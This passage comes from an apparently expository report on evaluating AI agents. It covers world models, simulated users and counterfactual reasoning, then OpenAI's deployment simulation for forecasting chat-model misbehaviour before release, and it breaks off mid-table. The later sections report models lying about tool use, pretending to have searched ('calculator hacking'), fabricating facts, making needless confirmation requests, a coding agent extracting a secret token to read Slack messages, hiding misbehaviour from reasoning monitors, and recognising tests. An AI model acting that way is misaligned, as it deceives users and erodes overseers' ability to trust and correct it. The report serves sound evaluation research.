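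The argument starts from importance sampling, which reweights the old agent's runs by the ratios π/b. The old agent's probabilities, b, are often unknown, so the method drops them and weights the runs by π alone. The paper mistakenly says that, with a perfect model and full-strength guidance, this still gives exactly the new agent's runs. Its proof omits the product of the old agent's probabilities when it calculates the total probability.

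For a single decision by the database agent, multiplying the old policy's probabilities by the candidate's gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for a write and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a check. After rescaling, each has a probability of 0.5, although the candidate's probability of writing is 0.8.

In ADWM's rollouts, the new agent chooses its own actions, so this particular error doesn't arise. The guidance instead changes the environment's replies. If o′ is a possible reply, the method multiplies its probability by a factor that depends on the actions that might follow. With the correct ratios, that factor would be

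C(o′) = E_b[ Π_{u>t} π(a_u|h_u) / b(a_u|h_u) ] = 1,

because importance weights always average 1 when coverage holds. It would be the same for every reply, so the correct guidance is none at all. This makes sense, because a website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the visitor is going to do next.

Without b in the denominator, the factor varies. Suppose an online form accepts or rejects an entry with equal probability. After an acceptance, both agents always press "continue", so the factor for the next step is 1. After a rejection, both choose equally among four ways of correcting the entry, so the factor is 4 × ¼ × ¼ = ¼. The guided simulator would then accept the entry 80% of the time instead of 50%, simply because the agents behave more predictably after an acceptance.

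ADWM uses a weaker approximation of this factor and looks only five steps ahead, so the bias may be smaller in practice. Guidance improved the rankings. Without it, the correlation on the shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30. Guidance may have helped by compensating for faults in the learned model. But the paper also describes it as the main mechanism for "keeping trajectories on a successful path" when there are no rewards along the way, which a simulator for evaluation shouldn't do. An evaluator could turn the guidance off and check whether the estimates come closer to the real success rates.

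The robot method STITCH-OPE also steers a diffusion model towards the target policy. Steering is better justified there because the model generates the actions as well as the states, whereas ADWM gets its actions from the agent itself.

### Simulated users

A language model can also play the person an agent is talking to. Unlike the angry customer who remembers refusing a $20 refund, a simulated customer remembers only what is in the conversation, so the evaluator can restart it at any point. Li and colleagues treat users as another kind of world for a model to simulate, with preferences, intentions and progress through a task in place of files and web pages.

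A simulated user may be too cooperative, especially if the model playing the user was trained to be a helpful assistant. Real customers misread questions, give the wrong order number and leave halfway through. Suppose an agent needs three correct answers to solve a problem, and a real customer gives each one correctly 80% of the time. The agent will get all three in 51% of conversations, compared with 94% if a simulated customer gives each answer correctly 98% of the time.

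This would distort comparisons between agents as well as their scores. A better agent might solve the same problem with a single question and so succeed with 80% of real customers and 98% of simulated ones. Its lead over the agent that asks three questions would be 29 percentage points in reality but only 4 in the simulation. A small advantage elsewhere might then lead developers to choose the agent that asks three questions.

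Training simulated users on what people have written can make them more realistic. Li and colleagues describe a method that reversed the roles in 384,000 human conversations, so that the model learned to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. An evaluator could check the simulated users by having them talk to the agent already in service. If 15% of real customers abandon their conversations with that agent and almost no simulated ones do, the simulated users are too patient. Simulated users that pass this check could still be unrealistic with a new agent whose manner is very different, because people may react to it in ways that the recorded conversations don't contain.

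## Judging a single alternative action, before and after the event

An evaluator can use simulated websites and customers to measure how often an agent succeeds over many runs, or to help with a single decision. Before the agent acts, she (or the agent itself) can predict the result of each candidate action and compare the predictions. Afterwards, she also knows how the chosen action turned out. This is evidence about conditions she couldn't see, and she can use it to work out what a different action would have done.

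### Imagining the result of a click

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built WebDreamer, a web agent that looks one click ahead. At each step, a language model proposes several actions and drops those that look irrelevant. A world model then describes briefly what each remaining action would change on the page. Another prompt scores each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and WebDreamer averages several such scores. It takes the action

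a_t = argmax_a score(sim(o_t, a)),

where o_t is the current page, and repeats the procedure on the page that really follows. In one shopping task, the candidates were to click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box, and "Electronics" won with a score of 0.8.

The table gives success rates with GPT-4o as the world model. Tree search takes real actions on the site and backtracks by resetting it and repeating the earlier steps, so it can't run on live websites.

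| Benchmark | Tasks | No lookahead | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VisualWebArena (copies of websites) | 233 | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 100 | 26.0% | 37.0% | – |
| Mind2Web-Live (live websites) | 104 | 20.2% | 25.0% | – |

WebDreamer took three to four minutes per task on VisualWebArena, while tree search took 12 to 16. The gains are real but come from a small number of tasks. On Mind2Web-Live, the difference is five tasks.

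With Qwen2-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model, as its world model, the agent solved one task fewer than with no lookahead on two of the benchmarks, VisualWebArena and Mind2Web-Live. After training on 3.1 million web interactions, the same model did nearly as well as GPT-4o. Looking two or three steps ahead worked less well than looking one step ahead, because the simulator proposed plausible next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, until every option looked promising.

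A prediction can also be mostly accurate and still useless for choosing between actions. If an upvote changes one number on a long page, a world model can predict nearly the whole page correctly and miss that number. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) therefore trains a model to describe how one action's result differs from another's. The training data came from logs in which different runs reached the same page and then took different actions. A judge model compares the prediction with two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed an alternative, and the world model receives a reward if the judge picks the page that followed the action.

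On held-out examples, the judge picked correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for WebDreamer's trained model. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the whole page reached 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

In a test on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 13.9% of the time when it acted directly, 21.8% when it proposed five actions and chose among them, and 28.5% when it also had the predicted results of those actions. A little over half of the improvement therefore came from proposing and choosing among alternatives. With the predictions, GPT-4o completed 11 more tasks, which could partly be luck. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) found a smaller total gain on WebShop, a simulated store, where lookahead raised GPT-4o's success rate from 19.0% to 26.5% and took seven model calls per step.

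Accurate predictions don't always help agents choose better actions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models an exact copy of the environment in which to try actions first. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes onto targets. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did better on average, by one or two percentage points, and six models did worse. Some kept revising their plans without making progress. Requiring a simulation before every action reduced success further.

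Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the result is consistent with the desktop experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, in which even real screenshots of each action's outcome barely helped. WebDreamer leaves fewer choices to the agent, because its procedure sets in advance what to simulate and how to compare the results.

### Values for tool calls not taken

An agent can also compare actions without predicting what the next screen will look like. It needs only an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to eventual success,

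V(s, a) = Pr(success | s, a),

where s is everything that has happened so far. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, train a model to estimate this for tool calls, as part of a system called CITA. In a pilot study, they found that at 49% of decision points the tool an agent preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative. Mistakes were also hard to undo. After a failed run, going back one step left 95% of runs unrecoverable, and going back four steps still left 76%.

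A log shows only the call the agent made, so CITA has to get its comparisons elsewhere. Some come from real runs that reached similar situations and then used different tools. Others come from a language model that imagines how the task would continue after each of two calls and judges whether it would succeed. The rest come from synthetic runs over a graph of tools, where the value of a path is

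v = Π p_i · Π r_ij.

Here p_i is an invented success probability for tool i, and r_ij is an invented reliability for moving from tool i to tool j.

At each step, the agent proposes several tool calls and takes the one with the highest estimated value, weighted by the model's confidence in it. Across three benchmarks and two small language models, CITA's success rate averaged 9.9 percentage points higher than the best earlier method's. GPT-4o judged success by reading the record of tool calls and their outputs.

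Removing the synthetic runs lowered average success the most, from 49.7% to 38.6%. This is odd because those runs contain almost no evidence about which tools work. The paper's formulas give every frequently used tool roughly the same average success probability and treat a transition as reliable if the logged agents often made it. A path therefore scores well mainly because it is short and common. Such scores may be a good guide to sensible tool use, but they give little reason to treat V as a real probability. The comparisons from real runs can also be confounded. An evaluator relying on the numbers should first check some of them against branched runs.

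### Before an action that can't be undone

A method that always takes the highest-scoring candidate will act even if every candidate is bad. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) addresses this by sending rejected candidates back to the agent, with the judge's reasons, so that it can propose new ones. Sometimes the agent should do nothing yet. *CASEL* (2026) defines the expected harm of an action as

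r = p · c,

where p is the probability that the action is wrong and c is the cost if it is. The agent can then execute the action, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask for clarification, seek approval or abstain.

Suppose an agent wants to free disk space by deleting a folder that looks unused. Its world model predicts no harm, and such predictions are wrong 2% of the time. If the folder has a backup, a mistake costs $100 of somebody's time, so the expected harm is $2. Without a backup, a mistake costs $10,000 and the expected harm is $200. If asking the owner costs $5, the agent should delete the folder if it has a backup and ask first if it doesn't, although the world model predicts no harm in either case.

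The cost c should include the mistake's effects on the rest of the run. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later.

The probability p is hard to estimate because it must be the error rate among deletions the world model has approved, and accuracy on ordinary clicks provides little evidence about that rate. Even if 150 approved deletions contained no mistakes, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 2%.

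### Inferring the hidden conditions

After the agent has acted, the evaluator can use the outcome. She needs a structural causal model, which describes each result as a definite function of the recorded causes and some hidden noise:

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t).

The noise u_t stands for everything unrecorded that affects the result. Once u_t is fixed, nothing is left to chance.

Suppose again that an ordinary write corrupts the database whenever another process is using the same table (10% of the time), and that a bulk write corrupts it whenever another process is using either that table or a second one (20% of the time). Last Tuesday the agent made an ordinary write and the database was not corrupted. Would a bulk write have corrupted it?

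The evaluator answers in three steps. First, she infers the hidden conditions from what happened. The write was clean, so nobody was using the first table. Second, she changes the action to a bulk write. Third, she recomputes the result under the inferred conditions. The remaining danger is that a process was using only the second table, and the probability of that is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. An ordinary rollout would put the risk at 20% because it draws new conditions.

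Lars Buesing and colleagues applied these steps to whole runs in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (2018). For each logged run, their method samples hidden noise that fits what happened, replaces the old policy with the new one and simulates the run again with the same noise. The average result is the new policy's value,

J_π = E_τ E_{u|τ} [ R(τ_π(u)) ],

where τ is a logged run, u is the noise inferred from it, and R(τ_π(u)) is the reward the new policy would have earned under that noise. This holds because the hidden noise has the same distribution under both policies, and averaging the inferred noise over all logged runs recovers that distribution. If the causal model is right, the method therefore gives the same policy value as ordinary simulation, but it also shows which episodes would have gone differently.

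### Why experiments may not settle the answer

An agent can send a file through server A or server B, each of which fails half the time. A hidden coin toss determines which servers fail, in one of two possible ways. If the fault is shared, the servers either both fail or both work, whereas if it alternates, exactly one fails.

| Hidden coin | Server A | Server B, shared fault | Server B, alternating fault |
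|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Tails | Works | Works | Fails |

The agent used server A and the transfer failed, so the coin was heads. Server B would certainly have failed too if the fault was shared, but would certainly have worked if the fault was alternating.

No experiment that uses one server at a time can distinguish these cases. Even in a million randomised trials, each server would fail half the time in either case. A policy that always uses B also has the same value in both, since half of its transfers succeed, and only which transfers succeed differs. To find out which case is real, the evaluator would have to see both servers' results for the same coin toss, by sending one file through both at once or by branching from a complete copy of the system.

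*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that this limit applies to any world model trained on factual transitions, which are records of what followed the action actually taken. In its example, one action leads to an outcome U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another action might have led to either U or 1 − U. These two possibilities look the same in the data, so more data or a larger model wouldn't help distinguish them.

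A model that generates outcomes from random noise also can't establish what would have happened under another action. We can infer the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it for the other action, which resembles the three steps above. But swapping high and low noise values for just one of the actions would completely change the counterfactual answers without changing any prediction that data can test.

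### Bounds and assumptions

An evaluator who doesn't want to assume a mechanism can still calculate bounds. If two actions fail with probabilities p_A and p_B, then the probability that both would fail under the same conditions lies between

max(0, p_A + p_B − 1) and min(p_A, p_B).

For the two servers, the probability that both would fail is between 0 and 0.5. Dividing it by 0.5, the probability that A fails, gives the probability that B would also have failed when A did, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

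The bounds are narrower after a clean ordinary write. The chance that a bulk write would have corrupted the data is then between 11% and 22%, whatever the mechanism. After a corrupted ordinary write, that chance is again anywhere from 0 to 100%. Ordinary writes are clean 90% of the time, so a clean one reveals little about the hidden conditions, and the counterfactual probability can't be far from the overall 20% for bulk writes. Failures are often rare, so the bounds can be widest for the events people most want explained.

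An assumption can narrow these bounds. Of the severely ill patients in the earlier example, 60% survived with the drug and 50% without it. A treated patient who survived therefore had between a 17% and an 83% chance of surviving without the drug. The chance is exactly 83% under monotonicity, the assumption that the drug never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. Monotonicity also implies that every treated patient who died would have died anyway. It has to be justified by knowledge of the drug, because a rare fatal side effect would make it false and data that show each patient's outcome only with or only without the drug cannot confirm it.

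### The Gumbel-max construction

Monotonicity applies to outcomes with two values, such as survival and death. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) extends the idea to outcomes with any number of values. The table uses probabilities from one of the paper's examples, with blood pressure levels added as labels.

| Blood pressure afterwards | Treatment given | Alternative treatment |
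|---|---:|---:|
| Very low | 25% | 0% |
| Low | 25% | 25% |
| Normal | 30% | 25% |
| High | 20% | 50% |

The patient's pressure ended up low. What would it have been with the alternative?

A simple way to simulate chance is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point. Reusing that point for the alternative treatment gives a counterfactual, but the result depends on the order of the outcomes. In the order shown, the patient's pressure would have been normal. This is strange because the alternative makes normal pressure less likely and leaves low pressure as likely as before. If "high" comes before "normal" on the line, the counterfactual pressure is high instead.

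Oberst and Sontag rule out the strange answer with an assumption called counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, a different outcome j could have occurred instead only if the change of action raises j's probability by a larger factor than i's:

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i.

For this patient, the factor is 1 for low pressure, 0.83 for normal and 2.5 for high, so the pressure would have been either low or high.

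The Gumbel-max construction satisfies this condition and gives each answer a probability. It draws a random number v_j between 0 and 1 for each outcome, converts it to g_j = −log(−log v_j), and selects the outcome with the largest value of

log p_j + g_j.

Each outcome then occurs with exactly its own probability. For a counterfactual, the evaluator samples sets of g that would have produced the observed outcome. With these same sets, she substitutes the alternative action's probabilities p′ and finds the largest value again. Here the patient's pressure would have stayed low with probability 0.77 and been high with probability 0.23.

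These figures are precise only because the construction adds a mechanism that isn't in the data. In the two-server example, changing the action leaves both probabilities the same, so the construction implies that server B would certainly have failed too. That answer is wrong every time if the fault alternates between the servers.

Oberst and Sontag mainly use the method to find cases worth a closer look. They applied it to the sepsis policy that standard off-policy estimates had overrated. They had trained that policy on 1,000 simulated patients, with blood sugar and diabetes hidden from the learned model. Averaging counterfactual outcomes also overrated the policy, as expected, because the method uses the same faulty model.

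The individual cases were more informative. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge because it had no data on blood sugar. A doctor with the full chart could spot the mistake at once. Counterfactuals can therefore help an expert find a model's doubtful assumptions if she has information the model lacked.

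### Carrying over an observed disturbance

Physical systems sometimes justify a stronger assumption. Suppose a world model predicts that steering north takes a boat 10 metres north and steering east takes it 10 metres east. The boat steers north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east, because of a current that the model had no data on. If the current would have pushed the boat just as far east had it steered east, the boat would have ended up 13 metres east.

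*Counterfactual World Models* turns this reasoning into a general rule:

counterfactual = observed outcome + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a),

where μ is the world model's average prediction, a is the action taken and a′ is the alternative. The rule needs no extra training. It is exact if the hidden disturbance adds the same amount whatever the action. Otherwise its average squared error is the variance of Y(a′) − Y(a), the difference between the two actions' outcomes under the same disturbance. The paper divides this by the variance of the alternative's outcome:

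ρ = Var[Y(a′) − Y(a)] / Var[Y(a′)].

If ρ is below 1, the rule is more accurate than an ideal prediction that ignores the observed outcome. The paper assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time h, so each alters the other's effect only by first moving the system. It proves that ρ shrinks in proportion to h² if the dynamics are also smooth and different disturbances lead to measurably different outcomes.

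The paper tested the rule on images from four simulators: a robot hand, a ball-in-cup game, a reaching robot arm and a liquid-carrying task. The simulators could repeat an event with the same disturbance but a different action, which gave true counterfactuals for scoring but not for training. With the same world models, the rule raised the share of variation in the true outcomes that the predictions explained (R²) from 38–46% to 86–96%.

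A perfect simulator given everything except the disturbance would have reached only 49–51%, so knowing the actual outcome helped more than having a perfect model of what usually happens. The rule also found an action that would have reached a given goal in 35–69% of past events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that used the true simulator without the observed outcome. A separate model trained on labelled images supplied the positions and joint angles. Without those labels, the rule's R² was 73–94%.

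The rule fails when a disturbance multiplies the action. Suppose a motor delivers the full command on average but only 80% today, so a robot commanded to move 10 centimetres forward moves 8. For a command to move 10 centimetres back, the rule adds the same 2-centimetre backward error and predicts 12. The robot would actually move 8, so ignoring the earlier outcome and predicting 10 would have been more accurate. In the paper's test of such a fault on the robot hand, R² fell to 11% or less, compared with 41–42% for the uncorrected world models. The rule also fails for collisions, because a slightly different push may miss the object.

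Ordinary data can sometimes reveal the problem. If outcomes vary much more under one action than another, the disturbance must affect the two differently. Equal variation doesn't rule this out, because U and 1 − U vary equally but move in opposite directions. The evaluator therefore has to justify the assumption from how the system works. This is often possible for a boat or a robot arm moving freely, but much harder for a database, where a write either collides with another process or doesn't.

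### Removing luck from a comparison

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which causal model is true. For example, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use counterfactuals to train agents in *Look Back*. A learning algorithm must distinguish runs that went well because of the agent's action from runs that went well because of luck. A common method compares a run with several others from the same state, but their luck differs. *Look Back* compares it with counterfactual runs that have the same luck and differ only in the agent's actions.

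In the two-server example, if a successful transfer scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the true average of A's score minus B's is zero.

| How the evaluator pairs the trials | Possible differences | Variance |
|---|---|---:|
| Separate coin toss for each server | −1, 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Same coin toss, shared fault | Always 0 | 0 |
| Same coin toss, alternating fault | −1 or 1 | 1 |

All three comparisons are right on average. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that the training signal is unbiased when it uses exact counterfactuals from any causal model that matches the environment's probabilities, even if the model's mechanism is wrong. The choice of mechanism affects only the noise. Comparing actions under the same luck reduces the noise when luck mostly shifts the results of all actions together, and can increase it when luck favours one action over another.

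The paper also tests this on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which a running dinosaur must avoid cacti and birds. The researchers trained a diffusion world model on ordinary play, without any paired examples. Running the model backwards recovers the noise behind a real frame, and running it forwards from the same noise with "jump" instead of "stand" produces the alternative. Obstacles mostly stayed in place, with an average image error of 2.3, compared with 9.6 when the model generated the next frame from new noise.

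Agents trained with these counterfactuals hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with ordinary simulated runs. The second figure varied greatly over 15 training runs, so a few bad runs may explain much of the gap. An evaluator can likewise compare two policies with fewer simulated runs by exposing both to the same random events.

### Counterfactuals for language agents

A language model adds its own randomness because it usually samples each token. An evaluator who runs the model herself could treat tokens as the outcomes in a Gumbel-max model. She would save the random numbers, change the instructions, and generate the reply again with the same numbers.

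Reusing the same numbers stops making sense soon after the two replies diverge, because the numbers are tied to token positions rather than to roles in the sentence. If the new reply has one extra word near the beginning, the numbers that favoured "refund" as the twelfth token now favour it in a different part of the sentence.

The evaluator can instead compare what the replies do. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) use the term "abstract counterfactuals" in the title of their paper on language model agents. Suppose an agent told to limit refunds gives a refund in 20% of complaints, apologises in 50% and passes 30% to a manager. If it were told to keep customers happy, the shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%. In one conversation under the original instructions, the agent apologised. The Gumbel-max construction, applied to these three actions, gives a 56% chance that it would still have apologised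 under the new instructions and a 44% chance that it would have given a refund. The evaluator can then have the model write a reply of the chosen kind.

The result still depends on the Gumbel-max assumption and on how she groups the replies. If a curt apology and a warm one affect customers differently, they shouldn't count as the same action.

Users may also want to know how a whole run would have ended if they had worded their request differently. For example, someone who asked a travel agent program for a cheap flight may wonder what the fare would have been if they had asked for a short one. The evaluator has to infer the randomness in both the agent and the airline's system, so she might sample ten possible answers instead of relying on one. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build reliable ranges, can then produce a set of fares with a known chance of containing the true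 one.

To calibrate it, she needs past cases where she can find the true counterfactual, for example by rerunning a simulator with the same hidden conditions. For each of 99 such cases, she measures how far the true answer was from the nearest of the ten sampled answers, then sorts the distances. For 90% coverage she takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that distance is $40, her set for a new case includes every fare within $40 of any sampled answer. The set will contain the true fare at least 90% of the time if the new case comes from the same distribution as the others.

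The guarantee is an average over cases, so coverage could be much lower for an unusual request. It also applies only to the kind of ground truth she calibrated on. If her simulator gave the two servers a shared fault while the real fault alternated between them, her sets could always contain the simulator's answer and never the real one.

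## Forecasting a chat model's behaviour from past conversations

A company about to release a new chat model needs to know how often the model will mislead users or help them break the law. The company can't undo a release, but it has millions of conversations between users and the previous model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which takes one of these conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one.

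### From old conversations to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new chat model's behaviour from past conversations. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y, and keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix). The candidate model, X, then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and OpenAI adds any important ones to its list of misbehaviours. It then freezes the instructions for the graders, language models that check replies for each behaviour on the list.

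The forecast for behaviour c is the share of the new replies that the grader flags,

forecast of r_c(X) = r_c(X → Y),

where r_c(X) is the rate after release and X → Y means that X replied to prefixes from Y's conversations. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the two rates.

The forecast needs no importance weights because the candidate model writes the replies itself. The main problem with replaying logs is that they stop applying once the new agent departs from them, and the forecast avoids this by ending after one reply. It is therefore a one-turn approximation, in which the old model wrote all the earlier replies in the prefix and nobody responds to the candidate's reply.

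Suppose 100 users ask for an abusive message, and the old model refuses every time, so they give up. The candidate would write the message for 50 of them, and each of those users would then ask for three more and get them. The simulation would count 50 abusive replies, but after release there would be 200. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates, so such effects may be small for most behaviours.

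### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four ChatGPT reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying information. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply mainly to other kinds of conversation.

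The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty or shirking. The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
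|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, when in fact it tripled too.

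OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, 27 cases in all. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts predicted seven (54%). Three of the six changes the prompts missed were in extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so they couldn't predict a change.

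In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither did much better than guessing. An evaluator can't tell in advance which cases these will be, but she can check whether the simulation forecasts a large change. It forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of them.

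Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are always about a hundred times as common as others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives 0.87. Both methods were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

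Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this assumption of no change. They scored each forecast p by

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of flagged replies among N real ones. A lower loss is better. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the results didn't support the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Common behaviours affect this score most. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation. The simulation also did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only three of the other nine. It can therefore still be useful as a warning, since a forecast of no change never gives one.

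OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The figures above come from the second set. The first set, the only one OpenAI could have used in deciding whether to release the model, was not significantly better than assuming no change (p = 0.64) or using the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The second set did better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.006), but the researchers later found an error that had made the difficult prompts' forecasts look worse than they were. Correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047, which they don't treat as confirmatory because they had already seen the outcomes.

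Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that auditing simulated replies for new behaviours would have caught it before release. It was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it was fairly common, so we can infer little from it about how well the audit would find rarer ones.

### Unfaithful environments and shifted prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new model have different conversations. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own real conversations. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate then splits into two factors:

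r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

In the first factor, only the source of the prefixes changes. In the second, the model and the source of the prefixes stay the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. The two errors can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, but with a perfect environment no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that their software differed from the system that generates replies for ChatGPT users, a difference they have since corrected. A behaviour that depends on how the model uses its browser may be especially sensitive to such differences.

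The shift in prefixes mattered less, probably because people asked successive versions of ChatGPT for much the same things. A model with a major new ability could change what people ask for. Rates also typically varied more while a model was in service than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues therefore suggest using only the most recent conversations, although updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of the variation.

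An evaluator can measure the environment's error before a release by simulating the model already in service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a test with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. To forecast the effect of replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared two simulations,

r(5.6 → 5.5) / r(5.5 → 5.5),

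which removes any bias that multiplies both models' rates equally. It predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%) and about 40% fewer disallowed replies about mental health.

The card couldn't fairly check OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much since OpenAI made them. Even a successful check wouldn't reveal errors that the graders make consistently, since the same graders produce both the forecast and the outcome. If a grader missed half of all lies in both, the forecast would match the outcome exactly, but both would be half the true rate.

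### Simulated tools for coding agents

A single turn by a coding agent can include hundreds of commands, and each result affects what the agent does next. The evaluator usually can't restore everything those commands would touch. She also can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems, because it might do the damage she is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees of Codex, the company's coding agent.

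They gave the tool simulator four aids:

- The original run let it return the same result for an identical command and a plausible one for a similar command. It could also reproduce temporary failures, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code from the time of the conversation let it execute commands that needed nothing outside the copy.
- A searchable database of tool calls from other conversations showed what real replies look like.
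- Read-only access to network services let it look up what a request would probably have returned.

A judge model then received the shared beginning of a conversation and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In later tests with a newer judge, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which followed it in September 2026.

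This shows that the simulated runs contain few signs of simulation that the judge can detect, but not that the commands would have had the same consequences in reality. Suppose the agent deletes a cloud folder and the simulator reports that 12 files are gone. The real system might have rejected the command, or the folder might have held the only backup. The report would look plausible to the judge either way, as did the ALFWorld simulator's false report that a tissue box was in place. The original run also helps least when the new model takes a very different path, which is when evaluators most need reliable results.

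Some forecasts depend less on accurately simulating the consequences of an action than they might seem to. If an agent deletes a folder without permission, the monitor can flag the attempt whatever the simulator returns next. A simulator error before the attempt could matter more. For example, if the simulator grants access that the real system would refuse, the agent never meets the barrier it might have tried to get around.

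Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better test than asking a judge to tell simulated runs from real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates in Codex agreed roughly within their margins of error. This was a fairly easy case because GPT-5.4 had also produced the original runs. Some evidence also exists for a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that it would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size in its real internal traffic.

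OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts an improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model completed the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, and a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret token and used the token to read Slack messages.

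The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance alone. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, which could explain part of the fall. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could usually recognise highly destructive actions without the reasoning, so this is a bigger concern for subtler behaviour.

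### Whether models recognise the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI notes that this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also used monitors to search the tested model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any thoughts about grading or oversight.

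| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
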